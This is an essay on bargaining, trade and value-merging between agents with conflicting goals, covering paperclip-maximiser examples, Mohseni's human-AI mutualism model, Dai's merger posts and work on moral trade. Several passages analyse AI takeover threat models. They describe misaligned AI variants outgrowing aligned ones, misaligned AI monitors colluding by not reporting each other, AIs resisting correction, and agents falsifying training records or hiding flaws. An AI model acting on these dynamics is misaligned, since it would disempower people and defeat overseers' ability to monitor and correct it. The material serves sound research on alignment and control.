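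The proposal has a serious limitation for agents that could fight, because it doesn't account for what they expect to get from war. An even split gives the paperclip maximiser what it expects from war when each side would lose 10 units by fighting. If it would lose only 5, it would expect 55 and reject the split. Echenique and Núñez leave adding such an outside option to later work. Their scale is also not fully neutral, because somebody has to decide how much weight each possible outcome gets. They show that a suitable weighting can make almost any efficient outcome the compromise, so agents who disagreed about the split could also disagree about the weights. They present the scale as a practical proposal and say that the ethical problem of comparing people's gains remains unsolved.

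### Bargains that are worse than never meeting

A settlement can leave an agent better off than a war would, but worse off than before it met its rival. Suppose each maximiser had 50 units before they met. The staple maximiser now expects only 30 units from a war, so it accepts 40 in the 60–40 split. The agents waste nothing and both prefer the bargain to fighting, but the staple maximiser has 10 fewer units than it had before the meeting.

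Mohseni (2026) uses a simple game-theoretic model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* to argue that the same thing could happen between people and machines. Mohseni disputes the hope that, whatever AI cares about, it and humans will remain partners because each will need the other, or because AI will stay subordinate or obey the law. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism, and they judge it by how each partner would do without the other. Bargaining theory guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it gets if no agreement is reached, and that can be much worse than how it would do without the other party.

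In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share x. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline payoff was about 0.63. If AI triples s, humans need only a third of the resources to reach that baseline.

The AI's capability, κ, is the amount of its goal that it produces from each unit of resources. With a share of 1 − x, it produces κ(1 − x), provided that humans get enough to keep up the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. If they get less, it produces only a fraction θ of that amount. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. At 0 it can do nothing without humans, and at 1 it doesn't need them. Its payoff is

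(1 − α) × goal output + α × human payoff,

where α is its alignment, the weight it gives to how well humans do. An AI with α = 0 gives resources to humans only as payment, and one with α = 1 has no other goal than their payoff.

If bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction δ of their baseline, perhaps in a war or because the AI outbids them for land and energy. The AI gets what it could produce alone with all the resources, less any damage humans can do to it. Given these fallback outcomes, the two sides settle on Nash's solution, with extra weight for the AI's bargaining power.

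Mohseni's main theorem concerns an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. Alone, it would produce κθ. In a partnership where humans get a share x, it gets κ(1 − x), so it gains only if x is less than 1 − θ. If humans need a third of the resources to reach their baseline, both sides can gain only while θ is below two thirds. The AI's capability, κ, does not affect this condition because it multiplies both amounts. A very powerful AI could therefore still be a good partner if it depended heavily on humans, while a much weaker AI could not be one if it did not need them.

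Humans have a second kind of leverage if they can damage the AI. Let γ be the damage they could do, as a fraction of what the AI could produce at full strength. The AI can then prefer a deal that keeps humans above their baseline as long as the share they need is less than

(1 − θ) + γ.

Humans who need a third of the resources would have to be able to destroy more than a third of a fully independent AI's output to secure that share. As the AI produces more, a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output, so this leverage shrinks unless humans' capacity for damage grows as fast as that output. An AI that leaves humans alone only because they could hurt it would be better off if they did not exist, so Mohseni doesn't count the relationship as a mutualism.

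Leverage makes a good bargain possible but doesn't ensure it. Suppose the AI depends entirely on humans but has nearly all the bargaining power, and humans would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed. If a small share is enough to keep human labour going, the AI will offer humans just enough to match what they would get without a deal. With the numbers above, that is about 13% of the resources. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Without any alignment, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

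Once the AI no longer needs humans and they cannot hurt it, only its alignment can keep them above their baseline. To leave them the share they need, which Mohseni writes as x_h, the AI gives up κx_h of its own goal in return for a human payoff of 0.63. It must therefore care enough about that payoff to make the exchange worthwhile. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the alignment it needs is

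κ/(κ + u′),

where u′ is how much humans gain from a little more of the resources once they are back at their baseline. In the example where humans are three times as productive, u′ is about 1.1. An AI with a capability of 1 then needs an alignment of 0.48. At a capability of 10 it needs 0.90, and at 100 it needs 0.99.

The particular numbers mean little because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The trend towards 1 holds in any units, but only if the AI's goal is insatiable, so that the value it gets from further resources grows without bound relative to their value to humans. A paperclip maximiser has such a goal. For AIs with high independence and high bargaining power, when humans would lose a lot from conflict, Mohseni calculated a median required alignment of 0.98 if the goal's value grew with capability and 0.51 if it didn't.

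Alignment may not last either. Mohseni imagines a population of AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing, so the misaligned variants grow faster unless something penalises them. Suppose aligned variants leave humans 30%. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 40% of their resources, the expected penalty is 20%, which is less than the 30% that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants spread. If monitors catch three quarters and take 80%, the expected penalty rises to 60% and misaligned variants die out.

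The second result becomes less secure if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors do not report anyone. The expected penalty then falls as misaligned variants become more common. In this example, it falls to 30% when half the population is misaligned. Aligned variants recover if the misaligned share is below half, and misaligned variants take over if it is above half. The result requires somebody who can tell the variants apart, but not a police force, since Mohseni counts developers who retire a bad model and customers who abandon it among the sources of penalties.

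The model also mostly treats humanity as one party, which overstates most people's bargaining position. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the supply of computer chips, could stay above its baseline long after everyone else fell below theirs.

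Mohseni's proof assumes that AI becomes more independent and harder to hurt as it becomes more capable. But if new tasks that only humans can do keep appearing, AI may continue to depend on humans. The model also allows for an AI that leaves humans alone, in which case they lose nothing when bargaining fails and keep their baseline. An AI with an insatiable goal would not leave them alone, because it has a use for whatever they hold.

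### Whether trade would be good for humans

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has made the best-known case that misaligned AIs would rather trade than fight. He made it in a 2024 online discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett replied that war is usually costlier and riskier than compromise for rational parties who can communicate, largely regardless of what they value. He saw no reason why AIs should be different from the strangers, firms and countries that economists routinely model as if they shared no goals, since those models rarely predict war as the normal state of affairs.

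The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that economists still disagree about what causes wars, and that the simplest model, in which rational agents always settle, is a poor guide. Humans might overrate their chances against AIs, or have no way to be sure that an AI would keep its promises once it was stronger. Dai also thought that empathy must account for some of today's peace among humans. Barnett answered that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common, and that wealth or trade might explain the change just as well.

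Fearon's model supports Barnett on the narrow point that the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser, which share no values, still have a range of splits that both prefer to war. But those splits can still be bad for the weaker side. If an AI had a 0.99 probability of winning a war over 100 units and would lose one unit by fighting, it would expect 98 units from war and would not accept less in peace. Humans could get at most two units, and fewer if the AI bargained hard. Goldstein leaves AIs much stronger than humans out of his analysis for a similar reason. He compares the situation to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses so little by fighting that there is little bargaining for a model to explain.

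A small share might still be plenty if the total is large enough. *Agenda*, an essay about how humans could trade with misaligned AIs, describes a hypothetical AI that has a 99.9% chance of taking over and asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe. The remaining thousandth is far more than humans have now, and the essay presents the deal as much better for them than a fight they would almost certainly lose, though also as proof that efforts to align AI had already failed. The same share of the Earth would be less comfortable, because humans need much of its land and energy to live as they do.

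Barnett has also argued that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them, since satisfying them would take few resources. Mohseni accepts this where the AI's goal is bounded and humans want only to consume. Economic growth reduces the share of resources needed to keep humans, but it doesn't give an indifferent AI with an insatiable goal any reason to keep them, because it could still use whatever it leaves them for its goal. Humans may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI with even a modest goal has a motive to resist correction that would change that goal. In that case some alignment is necessary however little humans consume.

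Law might protect the weaker side, as it protects retired people who could not defend their savings by force. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that humans could live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce such a law after humans have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, its willingness to protect humans again depends on its alignment.

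The terms of a deal also depend on what humans do before they negotiate. In another of the essay's examples, an AI that thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over offers to give up the attempt in return for 20% of the resources. The developers then reveal defences the AI had not known about, which show that its real chance is nearer 5%, so its share falls to match.

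## Merging two goals into one agent

A settlement leaves two agents with separate goals, so each has to keep checking that the other sticks to the deal. They could avoid this by replacing themselves with a single successor that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. Dai (2008) reached this idea in the mailing-list post *trade or merge?* by comparing AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the expense of getting managers and staff to act in the owners' interest.

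Dai argued that AIs could merge without lasting agency costs by building a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and physical assets. They would need to check its goal only once, while building it. If that is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent that makes all the decisions. Minds that couldn't merge but could modify themselves might all adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party confirming that they had. Dai thought this second process might stop when two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

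The name "values handshake" comes from *The Hour I First Believed*, a 2018 April Fools' Day post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Scott Alexander used the idea there as one step in a half-serious argument about God. In the post's example, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. Both AIs can work out that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war. But a war might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and a desperate loser might wreck the universe. So both rewrite themselves as an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

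### What the agents have to do

The paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser would first reveal their goals, since neither can judge a compromise without knowing what the other wants. They would then agree how much weight their successor should give each goal. Alexander's AIs base the weights on their chances of victory, but any bargaining rule could set them. Next they would build the successor somewhere both could watch, and check that it had the agreed goal. They would then hand over their matter to it in instalments, perhaps a tenth at a time, so that an agent that stopped halfway could cheat the other of only one instalment. Finally, both would shut down.

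The Slate Star Codex story gives two reasons to prefer merging the two agents to a treaty that divides the universe. A single agent presents a united front to any third party, and it can put each resource to its best use without trading.

Suppose 50 of the 100 units of matter are soft ore, which yields two paperclips or one staple per unit, and 50 are hard ore, which yields one paperclip or two staples. If the agents divide each ore 60–40 and don't trade, they make 90 paperclips and 60 staples. A successor could turn all the soft ore into paperclips and all the hard ore into staples, making 100 of each. The agents could get the same result by swapping 30 units of hard ore for 20 of soft, so the merger saves them only the work of arranging and enforcing the swap. That work may be small for two kinds of ore but large for millions of resources.

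### Why a weighted sum can serve only one goal

Dai's successor and Alexander's successor use the resources differently. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Dai's maximises 0.6x + 0.4y, where x is the number of paperclips and y the number of staples. If all 100 units are alike, each adds 0.6 as a paperclip or 0.4 as a staple, so the successor makes 100 paperclips and no staples, for a score of 60. Alexander's mix of 60 paperclips and 40 staples would score 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. A staple maximiser that could expect 30 staples from a war would refuse to merge on Dai's terms.

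Adjusting the weights doesn't help. If the staple weight is even slightly larger than the paperclip weight, the successor makes only staples. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all divisions, and the smallest difference in the resources needed to make each product would determine which one it makes. When the resources differ, a weighted sum can produce a mixture, but each product's share still isn't proportional to its weight. In the ore example, any paperclip weight between one third and two thirds leads to 100 of each. At 0.7, the successor makes 150 paperclips and no staples.

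*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) considers a paperclip AI and a staple AI that each get a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes their product, and 0 otherwise. They can't both win, and both lose if they fight a ruinous war or take half each. If they merge into a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If it could fill the universe with paperclips with probability 0.95 and with staples with probability 0.94, it would always choose paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it will not agree to the merger.

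Both AIs might accept a coin toss, which would give each almost an even chance of its preferred outcome. But an agent that maximises expected utility never ranks a coin toss between two outcomes above both outcomes, because the value of the toss is an average of theirs. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into a successor that is irrational under standard decision theory, and that the theory, which was designed for individuals, might need a broader idea of rationality for agents that represent groups.

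### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is still a strong argument for the weighted sum. Suppose the members of a group all maximise expected utility and agree about the probabilities. Suppose the group also maximises expected utility, and is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, the weights can be positive.

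Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derive a version for a machine that acts on behalf of two parties. Each plan the machine could follow can be plotted as a point, with expected paperclips on one axis and expected staples on the other. The machine can also choose between plans at random, so every point on a straight line between two achievable points is achievable too, and the achievable points form a shape without dents. Through any efficient point on the edge of this shape, one can draw a straight line that doesn't cut into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which the plan at that point maximises the weighted sum of expected paperclips and staples.

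For the two maximisers with 100 identical units, the efficient edge is a straight line from 100 paperclips to 100 staples. The 60–40 split maximises a weighted sum with equal weights, as the theorem requires, but so does every other split on that line. With unequal weights, the sum is highest when all the units go to the agent with the larger weight. The theorem is therefore correct here but doesn't help in choosing a division.

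*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the edge becomes curved. If the value of each additional paperclip fell steadily, so that the hundredth counted 2% less than the first, and the same were true of staples, weights of about 0.501 and 0.499 would produce the 60–40 split. The agents would give up almost nothing, though they would have to set the weights very precisely.

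The theorem also doesn't determine which weights are fair. Johannes Treutlein, who works on decision theory, makes this point about Harsanyi's result in an online discussion, and Critch notes that a machine that completely ignores one party can still be efficient. The agents have to set the weights by bargaining, and the weights must leave each agent at least as well off as it would be without a merger.

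### Other rules for the successor

The agents could first hold a lottery that gives paperclips a 60% chance of winning, and then build an ordinary maximiser of the winning goal. Two linear agents value this as highly as a certain 60–40 split. It also works for Dai's two AIs, for whom no split is any good, and the successor breaks no rule of decision theory. Some of Dai's puzzle remains, because the agents compromise only through the lottery and the successor has only the winner's goal. The agents need to hand over their matter before the draw, so that the loser can't back out.

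The agents could instead write a fixed division into the agreement, requiring the successor to use 60% of all matter for paperclips and 40% for staples. This is easy to check, but the successor can't adjust if resources differ in ways the agents didn't anticipate.

The successor could instead maximise the Nash product, which is (x − 50) × (y − 30) if war is again worth 50 paperclips to one agent and 30 staples to the other. The table compares the rules, using the same values for war in both columns.

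| Rule | 100 identical units | 50 units each of soft and hard ore |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.6 and 0.4 | 100 paperclips, 0 staples | 100 paperclips, 100 staples |
| Lottery, 60% for paperclips | 60 paperclips, 40 staples on average | 90 paperclips, 60 staples on average |
| Fixed division, 60–40 | 60 paperclips, 40 staples | 90 paperclips, 60 staples |
| Nash product | 60 paperclips, 40 staples | 100 paperclips, 100 staples |

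The Nash product does well in both columns, but it can reject a gamble that both original agents prefer. Suppose the successor must choose between a certain 58 paperclips and 38 staples, and a gamble with a 60% chance of 100 paperclips and a 40% chance of 100 staples. Both agents would prefer the gamble, which is worth 60 paperclips to one and 40 staples to the other. But the product of their gains is 8 × 8 = 64 for the certain outcome and negative for either result of the gamble, so a successor that scores each outcome by its product turns the gamble down. It could instead multiply the expected gains, which favours the gamble by 100 to 64, but it would then have to stick to its plan after the result was known, when the same calculation might favour a different one. Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids both problems.

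Lee, Kondor and Ngo, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, find a related difference between adding and multiplying. They represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and prove that averaging the members' distributions can't leave every member strictly better off. Multiplying the distributions, with each raised to a power that acts as its weight, can, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. If the only possibilities were all paperclips and all staples, neither method would benefit both agents.

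### When the agents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities. Dai gave a second example to show that a merger can fail when they don't. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs a dollar, which would be worth 2 units of utility if spent on something else, and each AI values the contents at 3. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they believe in different combinations. Separately, each would try its own guess, because the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, for an expected value of only 1.35, and would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this and would refuse to merge.

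Critch's main result, which appears in both papers, describes what an efficient successor does in such cases. It judges each agent's prospects by that agent's own beliefs, and at every step it maximises

w₁ × P₁ × (first agent's expected utility) + w₂ × P₂ × (second agent's expected utility).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the agents agreed on at the start. P₁ is the probability that the first agent's original beliefs gave to everything the successor has observed since, given the successor's actions, and P₂ is the same for the second agent. Influence therefore shifts towards whichever agent predicted better. If one agent's beliefs made each of ten observations twice as likely as the other's did, its weight would grow about a thousandfold relative to the other's.

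Critch and Russell illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, yet both expect to do better if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing.

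A robot with fixed equal weights would always cut the cake in half. Under Critch's rule, seeing a red cake changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for the other owner. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while halving it scores only 10, so the robot gives it all to Alice, in effect settling a bet between the owners about the cake's color. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can give both owners an expected utility of 27.

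Agents whose utility is linear in the number of units made would bet everything on a factual disagreement. Suppose the paperclip maximiser thinks there is a 70% chance that an asteroid contains iron, the staple maximiser thinks the chance is 40%, and their starting weights are equal. The successor makes 100 paperclips if it finds iron and 100 staples if it doesn't. The paperclip maximiser expects 70 paperclips and the staple maximiser expects 60 staples, so both prefer this to an even split of 50 each. Their expectations add up to 130, but only 100 units will be made, so at least one agent is too optimistic.

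The result applies only if each agent knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If the staple maximiser had surveyed the asteroid, its rival should have revised its own estimate instead of betting. Critch suggests that an agent might give up some of its weight in return for such information. Critch and Russell add that the owners must be willing to keep to the contract after one of them loses the bets. A full merger has an advantage in this respect, because the losing agent has shut down and has no resources left to fight with.

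### Whether real agents could merge

All the formulas assume that each agent has a utility function that somebody can read and combine with another. Today's AI systems are neural networks trained on data, and nobody writes a utility function into them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues say in *Utility Engineering* that it is unclear whether current AIs have meaningful values, and they use utility functions to study how coherent the AIs' preferences are. But even a function that matched all of a system's choices would only describe its behaviour, without identifying a part of the network that engineers could remove and build into a successor.

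Dai has replied that agents without explicit utility functions can still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. The nearest human equivalent might be a couple raising a child, but Dai expects AIs to find building a successor much easier and to need far fewer resources. The AIs might also locate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and train the successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs, without writing the goals down.

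This is a good answer to the claim that a merger needs a formula, but the agents would still have to know how to build a mind with the values they chose. An AI that couldn't reliably pass on its own goal couldn't reliably pass on a compromise either. Dai thinks that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, would have an advantage in merging, which would put anyone whose values are hard to specify at a disadvantage.

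Agents also have a motive to lie before the merger. Critch points out that they may exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, or misstate their beliefs. Under Nash's solution, the staple maximiser could raise its share from 40 units to 45 by claiming that war is worth 40 units to it when the true figure is 30. If the paperclip maximiser also exaggerated and claimed 65, the two claims would total more than 100, and the agents might abandon a merger that both wanted.

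Inspecting each other's programs may not be enough, because an agent can change itself before the inspection. A staple maximiser could rewrite itself to refuse anything below 45 units, and its claim that it would refuse less would then be true. The agents could bargain based on the goals they had before negotiations began, using records of their training as evidence, but a capable agent might falsify those records.

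Some procedures don't depend on honesty. If one agent divides the matter into two piles and the other chooses, the divider does best by making the piles equal. But an even split gives the paperclip maximiser only the 50 units it already expects from war, so it gains nothing by taking part.

The last difficulty is checking the successor. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running, since both parties can watch the new one being built. That is plausible for a program with its goal written in readable code. With a trained neural network, the agents could watch every step of the training and still be unsure what goal the resulting network would pursue. A more capable agent might also hide a flaw from its partner, so joint construction offers the most protection to agents of similar ability.

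If AIs do overcome these difficulties, humans could face serious consequences, two of which Dai described in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, which weakens Hanson's hope that humans could rely on the same laws to protect their property. And an AI that lets humans shut it down or change its goals may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, because the second AI would not want a successor that humans could change. The first AI could still trade and sign treaties, so its disadvantage would depend on how much more AIs gain from merging than from ordinary agreements.

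## When the same resources can serve both goals

Bargaining and merging let agents keep what a fight would destroy, and they may gain much more than that, depending on what they value. Suppose that a fight between the paperclip agent and the staple agent would destroy nothing and would amount to a coin toss for all 100 units of matter. The table compares the toss with an agreement under three assumptions about what the agents want.

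| What the agents want | Coin toss, on average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited paperclips, but only ten staples | 50 paperclips, 5 staples | 90 paperclips, 10 staples |
| Unlimited amounts of both, and one object can serve as either at 80% efficiency | 50 paperclips, 50 staples | 80 paperclips, 80 staples |
| Unlimited amounts of both, and no object can serve as either | 50 paperclips, 50 staples | 50 paperclips, 50 staples |

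### Bounded values

An agent that wants only ten staples has a bounded value. The toss gives it an even chance of all ten, which is worth as much to it as five for certain, while the paperclip maximiser expects 50 paperclips. Both therefore prefer any division that gives the staple agent more than 5 units and less than 50. If it gets s units, and s is no more than ten, the product of the two agents' gains is

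(50 − s) × (s − 5).

This product keeps rising until s reaches ten. Beyond that, another unit doesn't benefit the staple agent and leaves the paperclip maximiser with one fewer, so Nash's rule gives the staple agent exactly the ten units it wants. If the staple agent had only a 10% chance of winning the toss, it would get 5.5 units, because the paperclip maximiser would expect 90 paperclips without a deal.

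The bounded agent gains certainty, and the paperclip maximiser gains the 90 units that its rival would have won half the time but had no use for.

### Hybrid goods

A hybrid good is a use of resources that serves two values at once. Suppose two agents share 100 units of matter, and each unit can make a device that both clips and staples. If each agent counts the device as 0.8 of the object it wants, turning all 100 units into these devices gives each agent the equivalent of 80 of those objects.

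If a hybrid has efficiency e, one unit of matter yields the equivalent of e paperclips and e staples, which would take 2e units to make separately. The hybrid saves matter only if e is greater than one half. At an efficiency of 1, each agent gets twice as much as from an even split. If the hybrid serves one goal better than the other, the two efficiencies must add up to more than 1. A hybrid that counts as 0.9 of a paperclip and 0.3 of a staple is still worth making, because the two add up to 1.2.

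The condition is the same however the agents divide the matter. If they would otherwise make 70 paperclips and 30 staples, they can instead take 30 units of matter from each product and turn those 60 units into hybrids at 80% efficiency. They then have the equivalent of 88 paperclips and 48 staples, a gain of 18 for each agent.

A hybrid can also shift bargaining power. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines staples designed with room for paperclips inside. The staple maximiser has no reason to fill that space, so it can ask for something in return. Suppose the agents would otherwise split 100 units of matter, with 60 going to the paperclip maximiser and 40 to the staple maximiser, and each unit made into staples can also hold 0.3 of a paperclip without reducing the number of staples. If the staple maximiser gets 50 units instead of 40, its rival still ends up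 with 65 paperclips instead of 60. The staple maximiser could ask for up to 57 units before its rival would do better to refuse.

Without a hybrid that serves both goals, two linear agents can gain only by avoiding waste because, as Tomasik notes, such an agent values a guaranteed two thirds of the resources no more than a two-thirds chance of getting them all. They can do better only if the resources differ, like the two kinds of ore that a merged agent could sort. In Tomasik's example, paperclip makers, who need the iron and carbon in planets, trade with a group that needs the energy of stars to run simulations of happy lives.

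### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

Real moral views rarely concern a single product, so people have more room to compromise than the two maximisers do. Tomasik's main example involves deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would give up most wildlife habitats to reduce that suffering. The two groups are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. Each group has an even chance of winning, so if each rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for both.

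They could instead agree to eliminate 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. The welfarists would keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulated wildlife that cannot suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists might rate this outcome at about 60. Both groups would then be certain of 60 instead of an expected 50.

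The gain comes from diminishing returns, since each group secures what matters most to it first and its later demands matter less. Tomasik draws this as a curve on which an outcome worth w to the welfarists is worth 100 − w²/100 to the ecologists. Raising w from 0 to 10 takes one point from the ecologists, but raising it from 90 to 100 takes 19. The curve also applies to unequal rivals. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the race would have an expected value of 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists, and Nash's rule would raise these to about 88 and 34.

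The figure of 60 is an assumption. Ecologists who cared equally about every lost animal would be left with 40 if 60% of the animals were eliminated, and neither side could gain from a deal without the other losing. Some people would also reject the substitutes. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to know there were predators in his woods and said that robots would satisfy him less. Others refuse to put a price on what they hold sacred. Offering them money tends to harden their position, although they are more willing to trade one sacred value for another.

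### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and eats meat out of convenience. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Neither would have made the change for its own sake, but each thinks the deal makes the world better for a small personal sacrifice.

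*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) distinguishes moral tastes from consumption tastes. Victoria wants fewer animals to suffer, no matter who eats them, so Paul can give her what she wants by changing his own diet. The paperclip maximiser likewise doesn't mind who makes the paperclips.

Ord's other main example shows that people can trade even when they are directly opposed on an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the two donations would cancel out, both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they also support. A paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser could not do this because neither cares about anything else.

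The deal can still appeal to both donors despite some disagreement about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each will see the two donations as equivalent to a net $500 for their own cause. They should still prefer to give $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as it does with their own campaigners.

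Ord observes that such trade is strikingly rare and sees lack of trust as the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, though she could check on him or require a deposit that he would lose if he cheated. She also has to trust that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and contracts can't provide it because even Paul may not know what he would have done.

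Attempts to organise moral trade have also run into legal trouble. In 2000 and 2004, websites matched American voters who wanted to swap votes across state lines. In 2000, for example, an Al Gore supporter in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution before a court declared the practice legal. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to pair donations to the Republicans with equal donations to the Democrats and send the money to charity instead, but it shut down before making any trades.

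### Sharing a much larger universe

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply moral trade to the far future. In their example, most people want a good society by ordinary standards, and one galaxy is enough for it. A minority of total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible, so they would use every galaxy they could reach. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority takes the rest, each gets nearly the best future it could hope for.

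Groups that are harder to satisfy can still trade if they rank resources differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons they might. Some may care about particular places, such as our solar system, or particular resources, such as habitable planets. Others may want resources soon, perhaps to help people who are alive now. Groups may also differ in their attitudes to risk. Even a very advanced civilisation could not eliminate risk, since it might not know whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy.

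The two maximisers could gain from a difference in patience in the same way. Suppose that 50 units of matter are available now and 50 in a century, and each agent owns half of each. The staple maximiser doesn't mind waiting, but the paperclip maximiser values a later unit at a tenth of an early one, so its holdings are worth 25 + 2.5 = 27.5 early units to it. If it trades all 25 of its later units for 10 of its rival's early ones, it has 35 early units, and the staple maximiser has 65 units in all instead of 50.

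If both agents value every unit equally, wherever and whenever they get it, this source of gain disappears, and only hybrid goods are left. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrids would help much here, because the most efficient way to serve one goal is probably very specific and of little use for the other. Suppose a mind designed purely for pleasure gets 1,000 times as much pleasure from a unit of energy as a mind that also has room for wisdom. The wiser mind is then only 0.001 times as efficient at producing pleasure, so it could be worth making only if it were almost perfectly efficient at producing wisdom. At low levels of technology, however, pursuing either goal might require much the same healthy, educated population. Their doubt is reasonable but speculative, since nobody has built such minds.

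When two agents share resources, how well one use serves both goals matters more than how alike the goals appear. Agents with similar values may have less to trade than agents with different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Annie and Bob both think worship is important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so no hybrid would satisfy them. Either of them could more easily make a deal with Claudia, for instance to build a temple in a forest and protect the trees. But if Annie and Bob each thought that worshipping the other's god was 80% as good as worshipping their own, either form of worship would work as a hybrid.

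### Goods that everyone values a little

Even a perfect hybrid can at most double what two linear agents with equal shares would get alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a way for linear agents to gain more. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. They all value simulated copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as flourishing civilisations, and hardly care about copies of anyone else. Acting alone, each would fill their galaxy with copies of themselves. If they all create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so each does 1,000 times better.

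The condition for this trade extends the one for hybrids. If N agents with equal shares all value a common good at a fraction m of their own favourite, they gain by switching to it when N × m is greater than 1. With two agents, m must exceed one half. But each person does best if everyone else switches while they go on making copies, so Forethought expects people would need something like taxation to make the trade work. The trade also requires each agent to value more than one thing, so the two maximisers cannot make it, because there is no third product that both of them want.

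Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, from April 2026, models a world with both bounded and linear agents. "Easygoers" have bounded values, and in an auction of space they bid mainly for the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, while "rivals" have linear values that need the same distant resources for something else. If all agents start with equal wealth, B bodhisattvas and R rivals split the distant resources, and the bodhisattvas get

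B/(B + R).

If there were ten bodhisattvas and 30 rivals, the bodhisattvas would get a quarter of the distant resources, whether there were a thousand easygoers or a billion. In this model, a contest between small groups of linear agents therefore decides who gets the distant resources, even if nearly everyone is easy to satisfy. The essay's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million, so the model is more useful for showing how the groups interact than for forecasting.

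### Whether advanced agents would have linear values

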